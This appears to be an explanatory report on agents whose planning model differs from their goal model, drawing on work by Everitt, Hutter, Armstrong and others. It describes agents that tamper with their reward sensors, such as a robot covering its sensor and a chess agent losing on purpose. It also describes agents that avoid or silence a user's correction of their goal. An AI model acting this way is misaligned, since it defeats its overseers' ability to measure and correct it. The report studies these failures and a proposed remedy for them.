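# Agents that plan with one model and take their goals from another

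## What it means to plan with one model and take the goal from another

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects. It must predict the result of each action and judge how good that result would be. In the simplest theories, a designer specifies the goal, and the agent is uncertain only about the world. But goals are often hard to specify, and success is often hard to observe, so many systems estimate one or the other from evidence such as a sensor reading or a person's feedback. That estimate also depends on probabilities, which may differ from the ones the agent uses to plan.

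Throughout this report, P stands for the planning model, the probabilities an agent uses to predict what will follow from each action. Q stands for the goal model, the probabilities it uses to estimate from evidence how good an outcome is, or which goal is the right one. When P and Q conflict, an agent can pick an action for its high score even though its own predictions imply a bad result. This problem occurs in thought experiments about a chess-playing agent that can alter its own reward sensor, and in language models that developers train against a reward model, a second network that scores answers.

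### Expected value and updating

An agent with a single model makes the simplest starting point. Let a history h be a sequence of actions and observations, let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, and let a utility function u attach a number to each history. The expected value of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · u(h)

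The agent takes the action with the highest V. When it has many steps to take, it chooses between policies, which are rules for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed so far.

Observations also change probabilities. Suppose a robot cleans a room but cannot see the floor, only the output of a dirt sensor. In 100 runs, the room ends up clean 77 times, and the sensor reads "clean" on 76 of those. It also reads "clean" on 4 of the 23 runs that leave the room dirty. Before any reading, the probability that a run has left the room clean is 0.77, which is called the prior. After a "clean" reading, which happens on 80 runs, the probability rises to 76/80, or 0.95. After any other reading, it falls to 1/20, or 0.05. These updated probabilities are called posteriors. Bayes' rule computes them from the prior and the likelihood, which is the probability of the reading if the room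 is clean and if it is dirty.

### The final-estimate agent

Now give the judging to a separate model. Write g(h) for the goal estimate, the value that Q leads the agent to expect given the history h. A final-estimate agent scores each action by the estimate it expects to hold once all the evidence is in:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · g(h)

If the uncertainty is about which goal is correct, g(h) averages over the candidates: g(h) = Σᵤ Q(u | h) · u(h). Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, value a policy this way, by its expected reward under whichever reward function the agent ends up learning. They write ξ for the prior over environments used for prediction (P here) and ρ for the rule that gives each reward function a probability after a complete history (Q here). Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*,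 use B and C for the same two roles.

The cleaning robot shows what can go wrong. It can either clean, which produces a "clean" reading with probability 0.8, or cover its sensor, which always produces a "clean" reading but leaves the room dirty. Its goal model comes from the 100 cleaning runs, so the model gives an expected cleanliness of 0.95 after a "clean" reading and 0.05 otherwise, however the robot got the reading. Cleaning therefore scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, while covering the sensor scores higher, at 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

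| Action | Chance of a "clean" reading | Score V(a) | Cleanliness expected under P itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Cover the sensor | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |

So the robot covers the sensor, even though P correctly predicts that the room will stay dirty. That prediction doesn't affect the score, because P is used only to predict the sensor's reading, which is then the input to Q.

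Wireheading means changing the signal that indicates success instead of achieving success. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the word to experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### The current-estimate agent

Alternatively, the agent can score the future by its current estimate of the goal and revise that estimate as evidence arrives. If hₜ is the history so far, a current-estimate agent replaces g(h) with Σᵤ Q(u | hₜ) · u(h). When it plans, it keeps the weights on the candidate goals at their current values, no matter how much it expects to learn.

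*Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on learned goals, illustrates the difference with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is either at home or at work, and the drone can check which before it flies. Suppose a delivery to the correct address scores 1, checking subtracts 0.1, and the two addresses are equally likely. A final-estimate drone scores checking at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and flying straight to either address at 0.5, so it checks. A current-estimate drone scores both addresses at 0.5 whatever the check would reveal, so it scores checking at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and doesn't check. Judging by the future estimate gives an agent its reason to learn, but it also gives the cleaning robot its reason to cover the sensor.

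There is still a respectable case for using the current estimate. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can rewrite their own goals or policies. They concluded that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of the rewriting and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent gains nothing by swapping its goal for an easier one, but it also gains nothing from having its goal corrected. Everitt and Hutter expect it to avoid learning, in the extreme case by removing its own ability to learn.

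How strongly a current-estimate agent resists correction also depends on whether it plans around future changes to its goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) examine a small grid world in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, and visiting the user corrects it. An agent that plans around future changes to its goal stays away from the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its present goal will guide all its later actions has no motive to avoid the user or seek them out. It passes by the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

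Switching to the current estimate does not by itself make the cleaning robot prefer cleaning. If the robot uses only its present probability that the room is clean, formed before any reading, both actions score the same, and it has no reason to cover the sensor or to clean. If it freezes today's rule for scoring readings, 0.95 for "clean" and 0.05 otherwise, covering the sensor still scores higher. Cleaning scores higher only if the frozen goal applies to the predicted room and not to the predicted reading. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues accordingly treats interference with a reward function and interference with its input as separate problems, and offers current-estimate planning as a remedy only for the first.

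### When the two models agree

P and Q agree when one joint distribution yields both of them for every available action. For the robot, that distribution covers the reading and the true state of the room together. Adding up over the states of the room gives the probability of each reading, which is P's contribution to the score. Fixing the reading and the action and averaging over the states of the room gives the goal estimate. If w is the room's true cleanliness and E stands for an average under the joint distribution, then

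V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · E[w | h, a] = E[w | a]

and the final-estimate agent simply picks the action that it expects to leave the room cleanest. The record of 100 runs is such a joint distribution for cleaning, which is why the two right-hand columns of the table match in that row. For covering, the joint distribution puts all its weight on a "clean" reading in a dirty room. The goal estimate there should be 0, and Q supplies 0.95.

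The words "every available action" matter because two models can agree on everything the agent has done so far and differ on one action it has never tried. An agent that searches for the highest score will tend to find that action if the difference raises its score. It also matters that P implies something about the room. If P covered only readings, Q would have nothing to contradict, and anyone could combine the two into a joint distribution afterwards.

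For uncertain goals, Armstrong and colleagues give a version of the condition in which the right goal depends only on which environment the agent is in. The agent's posterior over environments, which it also uses to make predictions, then determines its posterior over goals. Everitt and Hutter sketch how a designer might build a joint distribution over the true goal, the state of the world, the reward an evaluator gives and the reward the agent receives. The designer would have to specify, for every state, how the reward given turns into the reward received, including states in which the agent has tampered with the channel. Everitt and Hutter fear this is too hard in most settings. They also point out that a designer who managed it could have the agent maximise the reward given, which would likely solve the wireheading problem directly. They instead make the weaker assumption that P and Q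 assign the same probabilities to rewards wherever the channel is undisturbed.

### Where the conflict comes from

The cleaning robot's two models differ over how evidence is produced. P includes the cloth over the sensor, while Q treats every reading as coming from a working sensor. In Bayes' rule, Q's error is in the likelihood, and Everitt and colleagues explain in their paper on reward tampering why the likelihood is so easy to get wrong. The true goal never appears in the agent's data, so the agent cannot learn from experience how evidence depends on it, and the designer has to specify that relation. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. This assumption may describe an undisturbed person fairly well, but it does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted.

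This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a real case in which human evaluators watched video of a robot hand and rewarded the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of it. A goal model that treats such ratings as accurate inherits the evaluators' mistake about what the video showed.

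The two models can also disagree about the facts while agreeing on what the evidence means. Suppose the sandwich drone's planning model uses the customer's calendar and gives a probability of 0.9 that the customer is at work, while its goal model uses old orders and gives a probability of 0.9 that the customer is at home. Without a check, the drone flies to the house and scores the trip at 0.9, though under P the trip has only a 0.1 probability of reaching the customer. This kind of conflict is comparatively mild because reliably observing the customer's location would bring both models to the same answer. By contrast, more readings from a covered sensor would not help the cleaning robot. If Q treats each reading as new, reliable evidence, every additional "clean" makes the estimate worse.

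The remaining source is whose knowledge the goal model uses. People's stated wishes and ratings depend on what they believe. An owner who thinks a smell of bleach means a hygienic room will rate a bleached room highly, and a goal model fitted to those ratings will contain that belief along with the preference, whatever the robot's planning model implies about bleach. The two are hard to separate afterwards. Abram Demski's essay *Policy Alignment* describes an agent that wants to maximise love and cannot assign any value to a universe where love isn't real. The agent may seem to ignore evidence that love isn't real. Its choices fit equally well with not caring what happens in such a universe and with thinking such a universe extremely improbable. So a machine that keeps a person's apparent goal but substitutes its own beliefs may end up pursuing something the person never wanted. This can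 happen even if neither model is wrong about the sensor or the feedback, and more data about the room will not settle whose beliefs the machine ought to use.

### Two similar failures

A robot could also cover the sensor because it has a single, wrong model and believes that a cloth over the sensor removes dirt from the floor. Its predictions and its goal estimate agree, but both are false, and better information about cloths and floors would correct them. The robot with conflicting models already has that information, so improving P doesn't help, and it makes the problem worse if P becomes good enough to discover more ways to produce "clean" readings.

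Another robot has a single correct model and a wrongly written goal. Its designer told it to maximise the number of "clean" readings, and covering the sensor is the right way to do that. The designer has to rewrite the goal but can leave the robot's probabilities alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, can lead to wireheading in this way. The three robots are hard to tell apart by their behaviour, which is one reason to examine what an agent predicts as well as what it does.

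### How the split arose, and why engineers keep it

The final-estimate form goes back to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), which argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this is not what people want from them. The paper instead proposes "value learners", agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function if a designer supplies an account, Q, of what counts as evidence about it. In general, Q need not match the agent's own model of how the evidence came about.

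Soon afterwards, Hibbard proposed an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from that same model. He compares this with his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen. He cannot see them, so he judges their happiness from what he believes about them. In one of his worked examples, three hidden on-off variables cycle through seven configurations, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of the variables, earns utility when its action matches the third, and can overwrite what it observes. It leaves its observations alone because overwriting them would make its estimate of the third variable less accurate and so lower its expected utility. A cleaning robot built this way would score covering at 0.

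This approach requires the designer to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may fail to match anything in the model the agent later learns. Hibbard also argues from two examples and offers no general proof.

Most engineering has kept the parts separate. Armstrong and colleagues note that learning a reward function and optimising for it are typically different processes, usually at different stages. The data also differ, since each new observation tests a predictive model, whereas evidence about goals comes from people, who are slow and expensive to ask. Everitt and Hutter observe that when the agent represents the world inside a neural network, a designer may be unable to tell from that representation whether the agent believes it has modified its own sensors. A goal model would need that information to discount a bad reading.

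## When the disagreement makes an agent incoherent, and when it only changes what it values

Decision theorists call an agent incoherent when no single set of probabilities and utilities could produce its choices. The usual symptom is that it accepts a series of trades that together leave it worse off by its own standards, whatever happens. Many current-estimate agents are incoherent in this sense, but the cleaning robot is not, even though acting on a score that its own predictions contradict makes it look confused.

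### Why a final-estimate agent is coherent

In a final-estimate agent's score, g assigns each complete history a number that doesn't change as the agent observes more. A designer could have written the same numbers by hand as a utility function without changing the formula. So the agent maximises an ordinary expected value under P, however badly Q matches the world.

The agent is also consistent over time. Once it has seen part of a history, it updates P and averages the same g over the ways the history could continue. The value it gives a plan today therefore equals the average, under P, of the values it might give that plan tomorrow. A trader cannot count on selling the agent something today and buying it back for less tomorrow, because the agent expects no change in its own price.

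The trader can still sell the robot cloths. Under g, covering the sensor scores 0.18 more than cleaning, so the robot will give up as much as 0.18 for a cloth. This is a terrible trade by the designer's standard, but the robot comes out ahead as measured by g. More consistent reasoning would not change its choice, because the fault is that g is not the intended goal.

### A wrong probability can pass for an odd utility

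A similar translation works for beliefs about the world. Suppose an agent judges its options by Q. Let s range over the possible states of the world, and let u(s) be the utility of some option in state s. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(s) gives

Σₛ Q(s) · u(s) = Σₛ P(s) · [Q(s)/P(s)] · u(s)

The left side describes an agent that believes Q and has utility u, and the right side describes one that believes P and weights each state's utility by Q(s)/P(s). Both agents give every option the same score, so they make the same choices.

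The sandwich drone's customer is at work with probability 0.9 under P and at home with probability 0.9 under Q. The ratio Q/P is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for home and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for work. Suppose the drone can also leave the sandwich with a neighbour, which is worth 0.6 wherever the customer is.

| Option | Utility if at home | Utility if at work | Score under Q | Score under P with the rewritten utility |
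|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the house | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| Fly to the office | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 |
| Leave it with the neighbour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 × 5.4 + 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.6 |

Someone who assumes the drone has P's beliefs will conclude that it cares 81 times as much about reaching a customer at home as about reaching one at work. Someone who assumes it has Q's beliefs will predict the same flights but conclude that it just wants to deliver sandwiches.

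The rewriting works only if P gives some probability to every state to which Q gives some. If the calendar made P certain that the customer was at work, P would give zero probability to the customer being at home. No finite utility could make up for that, so the rewriting couldn't reproduce the flight to the house. The opposite mismatch does no harm. If Q rules out a state that P allows, the ratio is 0, and the translated agent thinks the state possible but doesn't care what happens in it. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that choices cannot distinguish a state with zero probability from a state in which every outcome has the same utility, so they don't reveal which states a person considers possible.

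New evidence seems to break the translation. A comment under the essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes a founder who has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion but would rather think of it as a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion. The founder then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the startup is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The actual estimate rises from 10 per cent to about 18, but the preferred one rises only from 90 per cent to about 95. To give the same expected payoff as the actual estimate, the preferred one would have to rise to 164 per cent, which is impossible.

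The calculation is right, but it translates only one of the founder's options. Suppose the alternative is a safe deal worth $0.5 billion whether the startup would have succeeded or failed. In the flattering version, that deal must be worth about $0.06 billion if the startup would have succeeded and $4.5 billion if it would have failed. The evidence then lowers the deal's expected value from $0.5 billion to about $0.29 billion, so the startup is worth about 3.3 times as much as the deal, exactly as in the honest version. In general, if the probability of the evidence given each state is the same under P and Q, updating multiplies Q(s)/P(s) by the same factor in every state, which doesn't change the agent's choices.

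A ratio that depends on the action is a bigger problem. For the cleaning robot, the ratio is 1 after cleaning, because the two models agree there. Suppose P gives a 1 per cent chance that somebody else cleans the room while the cloth is on the sensor. Q still gives a 0.95 chance of a clean room based on the reading, so the ratio for a clean room is 95. The translated robot would have to value a clean room 95 times as highly after covering its sensor as after cleaning. That is hardly a preference about rooms, and a utility that can vary freely with the action can fit any choice. If P gives no chance of a clean room after covering, as in the original case, even this translation fails, and only g, a utility over readings, remains.

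Choices based on probabilities and utilities that vary with the action usually violate the standard axioms of expected utility, but Baccelli shows that these variations can cancel out. In his example, one act pays 49, 25 or 1 depending on the state, and another pays 2, 2 or 32. Someone with linear utility for money who gives the states probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 finds the acts worth the same as sure payments of 25 and 8. So does someone who uses square-root utility and probabilities 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 for the first act, and logarithmic utility and probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for the second.

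### What choices leave open

Economists and statisticians ran into this problem when they tried to measure beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as though maximising expected utility under exactly one probability distribution. The distribution is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If utility can instead be state-dependent, then for any distribution that gives every relevant state a nonzero probability, the identity above yields a utility function that fits the same preferences. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independence a convention that the axioms do not imply.

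Baccelli adapts a two-currency example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose a dollar will be worth one pound if some event happens and two pounds if it doesn't. A person is indifferent between winning a pound if the event happens and winning a pound if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that pounds have a constant value infers that the person gives the event a probability of 1/2. But the person is also indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning half a dollar if it doesn't, so an observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value infers a probability of 1/3.

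*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two donors, April and Autumn, who both start funding research on AI alignment. April has come to think the work is 10 per cent likely to succeed, and she values success at 10 billion lives. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 per cent but now values success at 100 trillion lives. Both calculate an expected value of a billion lives, so they make the same donations.

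Richer data can separate a person's probabilities from their state-dependent utilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, do this by adding the preferences the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution and requiring the actual preferences to be consistent with them. Some economists have argued that observing a person who can influence the events would also separate them. Baccelli's later paper shows that this isn't enough in general, because the burden of exerting the influence may vary in a way that hides it.

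The theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey leaves some room for rewriting even without state-dependent utility. It gives every proposition both a probability and a utility, including propositions about the agent's own actions. The utility of a proposition is the probability-weighted average over the ways it could be true. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interprets the theorem that such numbers exist and restates how far preferences fix them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the mathematics. If P and U represent the preferences, and the scale gives a certainty the utility 0, so do

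P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c·U(A)) and U′(A) = a·U(A) / (1 + c·U(A))

for any a > 0 and any c that keeps 1 + c·U(A) positive for every proposition A. Suppose two equally likely propositions cover every possibility, one with utility 1 and the other with utility −1, and nothing is better or worse than these. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the utilities become 2/3 and −2. The rewritten person is more optimistic and dreads the bad outcome more, but ranks everything as before.

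This freedom is narrower than the one state-dependent utility allows, because it can only shift probability towards better or worse propositions. It disappears if utilities are unbounded both above and below, since c must then be 0. Broome attributes the difference from Savage's theory to the preferences each theory requires. Savage's theory requires preferences over arbitrary gambles, even one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, while Jeffrey's uses only prospects with the probabilities the person already assigns them.

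The results can look strange. *Probability is real and value is complex* describes a traveller who must take a left or a right path in one of two equally likely worlds. The traveller goes left because that path leads to the greater prize. After one such rewriting, going left becomes evidence for the world in which the right path is better, but the traveller still goes left.

Beliefs and values can still be different things inside the agent. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations that determine the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. For example, new orders could correct the drone's false belief about where the customer is, but they would not change a genuine fondness for home deliveries.

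### How a changing estimate turns into a loss

A current-estimate agent, which replaces its estimate as Q learns, can lose money for nothing if it can already predict the replacement.

Suppose there are two candidate goals, and Q gives each a probability of 0.5. A token is worth 1 under goal 1 and nothing under goal 2, while money is worth the same under both. Tomorrow the user will name a goal. Under Q, the user's answer is certain to be correct, so tomorrow Q's probability for goal 1 will be either 1 or 0. P, fitted to a record of such answers, gives a 0.9 probability that the user will name goal 2. The agent therefore values the token at 0.5 today, but according to P, it will value the token at 0.1 on average tomorrow.

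A trader sells the agent the token today for 0.49, which is less than the agent thinks it is worth today. Tomorrow the trader offers to buy it back for 0.01 more than the agent then thinks it is worth, and the agent accepts. The agent ends up without the token, and its money has changed by tomorrow's estimate minus 0.48, which is an average loss of 0.38.

The agent is certain to lose if every figure possible under P is below 0.48. If the user might name goal 1, the agent loses only in expectation, because the trader would have to buy the token back at 1.01 if the user did name it.

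The trader can remove even that risk with a side contract in which the agent receives 0.11 today and pays out tomorrow's figure. The agent agrees because the average payout under P is only 0.1.

| What P predicts for tomorrow's figure | Result of buying and reselling | Result with the side contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for certain | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 0.05 or 0.15, equally likely | −0.43 or −0.33 | −0.37 |
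| 0 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.1 | −0.48 or +0.52 | −0.37 |

So if the average changes predictably, a trader who can also deal in contracts on the estimate itself can guarantee that the agent loses money, without knowing which goal is right. Unlike the buyer of the cloth, this agent gets nothing it values in exchange, and it finishes with less money under either goal. A final-estimate agent would have valued the token at 0.1 from the start and turned down the first trade.

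Agreement on the average does not protect the current-estimate agent from a sure loss. Suppose P also expects the user to name each goal half the time, so that the average stays at 0.5. The agent still plans with weights of 0.5 whatever the answer will be. So today it will agree to sell a token for 0.51 if the user names goal 1, and to buy one for 0.49 if the user names goal 2. If the user names goal 1, the agent has to deliver a token it now values at 1, and will pay 0.99 to obtain one. If the user names goal 2, the agent holds a token it now considers worthless, and will sell it for 0.01. It loses 0.48 either way.

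### Reflection and Dutch books over time

A set of individually acceptable bets that together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. The philosopher David Lewis constructed one, with bets at different times, against people who do not update by Bayes' rule. Talbott (2001), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a version with three wagers that costs the victim exactly two cents in every case. Michael Goldstein, Bas van Fraassen and Brian Skyrms later aimed the same kind of argument at anyone who violates the principle of Reflection, which is

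P(X | I will later give X probability r) = r

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, describes a person who is sure that they couldn't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks they would believe they could. There is an even chance that they will get drunk. A bookmaker first offers a bet that pays 2 if they get drunk and can't drive safely, costs 2 if they get drunk and can, and costs 1 if they stay sober. While sober, the person values this bet at 1/2. If they get drunk, the bookmaker offers a second bet that pays 1 if they can drive safely and costs 3 if they can't. Anyone who accepts each bet when it is offered loses 1 overall, whether or not they get drunk.

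The token agent violates a mixed form of this principle, in which P forecasts the future estimate and Q supplies the present one. Unusually, neither model breaks Lewis's rule. Given its assumption that the user is infallible, Q updates correctly on the user's answer, and P may be perfectly calibrated about what the user will say. The loss arises because the agent uses P to predict the answer and Q to interpret it.

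*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) extends the idea from beliefs to desires. Its Desire Reflection principle requires that the desirability of a prospect today equal the average desirability you expect it to have later. In Arntzenius's example, someone would pay 10 cents today to have coffee instead of orange juice in two days, and knows that tomorrow they will pay another 10 cents to switch back. He relies only on a weaker principle, that updating on evidence should not by itself produce such a reversal. He argues that you should follow the advice of a friend who shares your beliefs and utilities but knows more, and that your better-informed future self is such a friend. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) discusses a similar averaging condition for an AI's estimate of the right goal.

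Wolfgang Schwarz sketches a proof that Reflection for belief implies Reflection for desire if one's beliefs change only through rational learning. If you know that an option will be worth x to you whatever you learn, then it is worth x to you now. The proof uses the same probabilities to predict the evidence and to value the option given that evidence. An agent that uses separate models for these two tasks can satisfy Reflection within each model and still have desires that drift.

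Exposure to a loss over time may not show that an agent is irrational. Maher's drinker seems sensible to distrust a future drunken opinion, and Maher rejects Reflection as a general requirement. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that some philosophers take such examples as evidence of a flaw in Dutch book arguments over time. Rachael Briggs proposed a test that would keep Lewis's argument and discard the argument for Reflection, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test misclassifies some cases of reasonable self-doubt. The token agent has a weaker excuse than the drinker. If it thinks the user's answers are unreliable, its goal model should not treat them as infallible, and if it thinks they are reliable, it should lower its price for the token today.

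### What an agent that looks ahead does instead

Maher's main reply to the Dutch book is that a drinker who knows they'll accept the second bet when drunk can work out that the first one leads to a loss of 1, so they refuse it. Arntzenius accepts the same reply in the coffee case, though he still finds the predictable reversal worrying.

The reply works for a current-estimate agent only if the agent plans around future changes to its goal. An agent that ignores those changes expects to keep the token, so it buys. An agent that anticipates them refuses the trade, but it also has a reason to avoid being corrected, as in the grid world of rocks and diamonds.

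Even an agent that looks ahead can lose if it isn't sure the second offer will come. Suppose it knows that tomorrow's figure will be 0.1, and the token costs 0.30 today. By today's estimate, the agent would gain 0.20 by keeping the token, but it would lose 0.19 by reselling it for 0.11. It buys if it puts the chance of the resale offer below about 51 per cent. As Maher says of such cases, risking a possible loss for a likely gain isn't irrational, and the loss is no longer certain when the agent chooses.

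Refusing trades does not help when the agent has to act on the new estimate. Suppose it must start one of two projects tomorrow. Project A is worth 1 under goal 1 and nothing under goal 2, while project B is worth nothing under goal 1 and 0.6 under goal 2. With today's even weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so the agent will start A if the user stays silent. If the user answers, P gives a 0.9 probability that the answer will be "goal 2" and the agent will switch to B. Under today's weights, hearing the answer is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32. The agent will give up as much as 0.18 in value to keep the user quiet, or to commit itself to A before the answer arrives. Even if P gave the two answers equal probability, the agent would give up as much as 0.1.

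Under Q alone, hearing the user's answer would raise the expected value from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose instead that the user is reliable and P is right about how often they name each goal. Then hearing the answer leads to an expected value of 0.64, while silence leads the agent to start a project worth 0.1. The agent gives up 0.18 to bring about the worse result. This makes sense only if the user's answer is unrelated to which goal is right, which is what a current-estimate agent assumes when it plans.

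Avoiding a change of opinion can be wise. Maher considers a drug that will make you certain how a coin will land without giving you any evidence about it. If a correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, the drug will lead you to make a bet worth −$0.50 on average, so you should not take it. He proves that, other things being equal, a change that violates Reflection never has a higher expected utility than one that satisfies it. This assumes you learn the same facts either way. If an informant has a 90 per cent chance of knowing how the coin will land, and talking to them would make you completely certain, the conversation is still worth $0.70, even though it leaves you overconfident.

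A current-estimate agent can recognize the danger of the drug, but it can't recognize the value of the informant when the question is about its own goal. Anyone who controls the user's channel can therefore charge the agent to keep the channel silent, and can charge it again before the next question.

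## Choosing evidence that makes the goal easier

A final-estimate agent scores the future by whatever goal the evidence will support, so it doesn't try to protect today's goal and has a reason to choose the evidence. The cleaning robot tampered with its sensor to exaggerate how well it had done a fixed task. An agent that is unsure what its task is can also falsify the evidence to make an easier task look like the right one.

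### A reward that also teaches the goal

Everitt and Hutter study this problem with an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state s, which includes the condition of the agent's sensor. A judge who knows the true utility function u* observes the state and issues an honest reward equal to u*(s). The agent sees only the reward r that its sensor reports. An undisturbed sensor reports the honest reward, but one that has been tampered with may report 1 regardless of what the judge issued.

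The planning model P gives the probability of each state after each action, P(s | a), and the probability of each reported reward in each state, P(r | s), which allows for tampering. The goal model Q starts with a prior Q(u) over candidate utility functions and treats every reported reward as honest. Each candidate therefore predicts the reward u(s) with certainty, and Bayes' rule removes the candidates that predicted anything else:

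Q(u | s, r) = Q(u) / Q(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

Here Q(r | s) is the total prior probability of the candidates that give state s the value r. The agent scores an action by

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · Σᵤ Q(u | s, r) · u(s)

This looks like an improvement on maximising reward, since the agent weighs up several goals and learns which is right. But every candidate that survives the update gives the state a value of exactly r, so the last sum equals r whatever the candidates' weights. That leaves

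V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r

which is the expected reported reward. The prior over goals has dropped out of the formula. However much a designer knows about the true goal and builds into Q(u), the agent has the same incentive to wirehead as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

The result holds only if at least one candidate predicted the reward that the sensor reports. Otherwise, Bayes' rule would divide by zero and Q would have no posterior.

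### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the incentive with a chess-playing agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost position. Rewards can be −1, 0 or 1. Both candidate utility functions assign 0 to the neutral position, but u₁ assigns −1 to the lost position and u₂ assigns it 1. Q assigns probability 2/3 to u₁, the true utility function, and 1/3 to u₂. The agent has complete control over its sensor.

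With an accurate sensor, the neutral position scores 0 and a loss scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should avoid losing. But if it loses and sets the sensor to report 1, the probability of u₂ rises from 1/3 to 1, because only u₂ is consistent with that reward. A loss is worth 1 under u₂, so losing and changing the sensor scores 1.

A plain reward maximiser could stay in the neutral position and set its sensor to 1 there, so it would not need to lose. For the goal-learning agent, a reward of 1 in the neutral position is inconsistent with both candidate goals, and Everitt and Hutter score that position at 0 whatever the sensor reading. Only a loss makes a reward of 1 consistent with a candidate goal. In this example, the information about chess in Q therefore makes the result worse, because the agent loses the game as well as tampering with its sensor.

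### Allowing only actions on which the models agree

After the falsified loss, P is certain that the reported reward will be 1, while Q gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement to detect tampering. They allow an action only if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

P(r | s) = Q(r | s)

They call such actions consistency-preserving, and the repaired agent takes the one with the highest V. They assume that at least one action passes, and that P and Q agree in every state where the sensor is undisturbed, so actions that don't tamper with the sensor always pass. The designer only needs to be able to get each model's probabilities, and doesn't have to list the possible kinds of tampering or work out from the agent's internal representation whether it believes its sensor is broken.

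The proof that this removes the incentive is short. Take an allowed action, a state it might lead to and a candidate u. The posterior probability of u, averaged over the rewards that P expects, is

Σᵣ P(r | s) · Q(u | s, r) = Σᵣ P(r | s) · Q(u) · Q(r | s, u) / Q(r | s)

The action passed the test, so P(r | s) and Q(r | s) cancel, which leaves

Q(u) · Σᵣ Q(r | s, u) = Q(u)

because the probabilities that u gives to the possible rewards add up to 1. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior. Substituting this into the agent's score gives

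V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · Σᵤ Q(u) · u(s)

The agent's score no longer includes the reported reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The neutral position scores 0 and a loss scores −1/3, so the agent avoids losing.

The agent can still learn, because its posterior only has to equal its prior on average, across the observations it might make. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk is evidence that there is milk, but deciding to look is not. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

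A current-estimate agent would also use the final formula. But the repaired agent still judges by its future posterior, and the average of that posterior equals today's weights only because the agent's actions are restricted.

| Action | Rewards P expects | Rewards Q expects | V(a) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
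| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | No |
| Lose, sensor swaps 1 and −1 | 1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1/3 | No |

Some falsifying actions do pass, and Everitt and Hutter name two: a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. Both are harmless in the neutral position, where the honest reward is 0 and neither changes it. Their definition excludes both in the lost position, although they write that both pass there too. A sensor stuck at 0 would report a reward that has zero probability under Q after a loss. With the swap, a 1 would be twice as likely as a −1 under P but half as likely under Q. The swap would also score 1/3, so the agent would go back to losing on purpose if the test allowed it.

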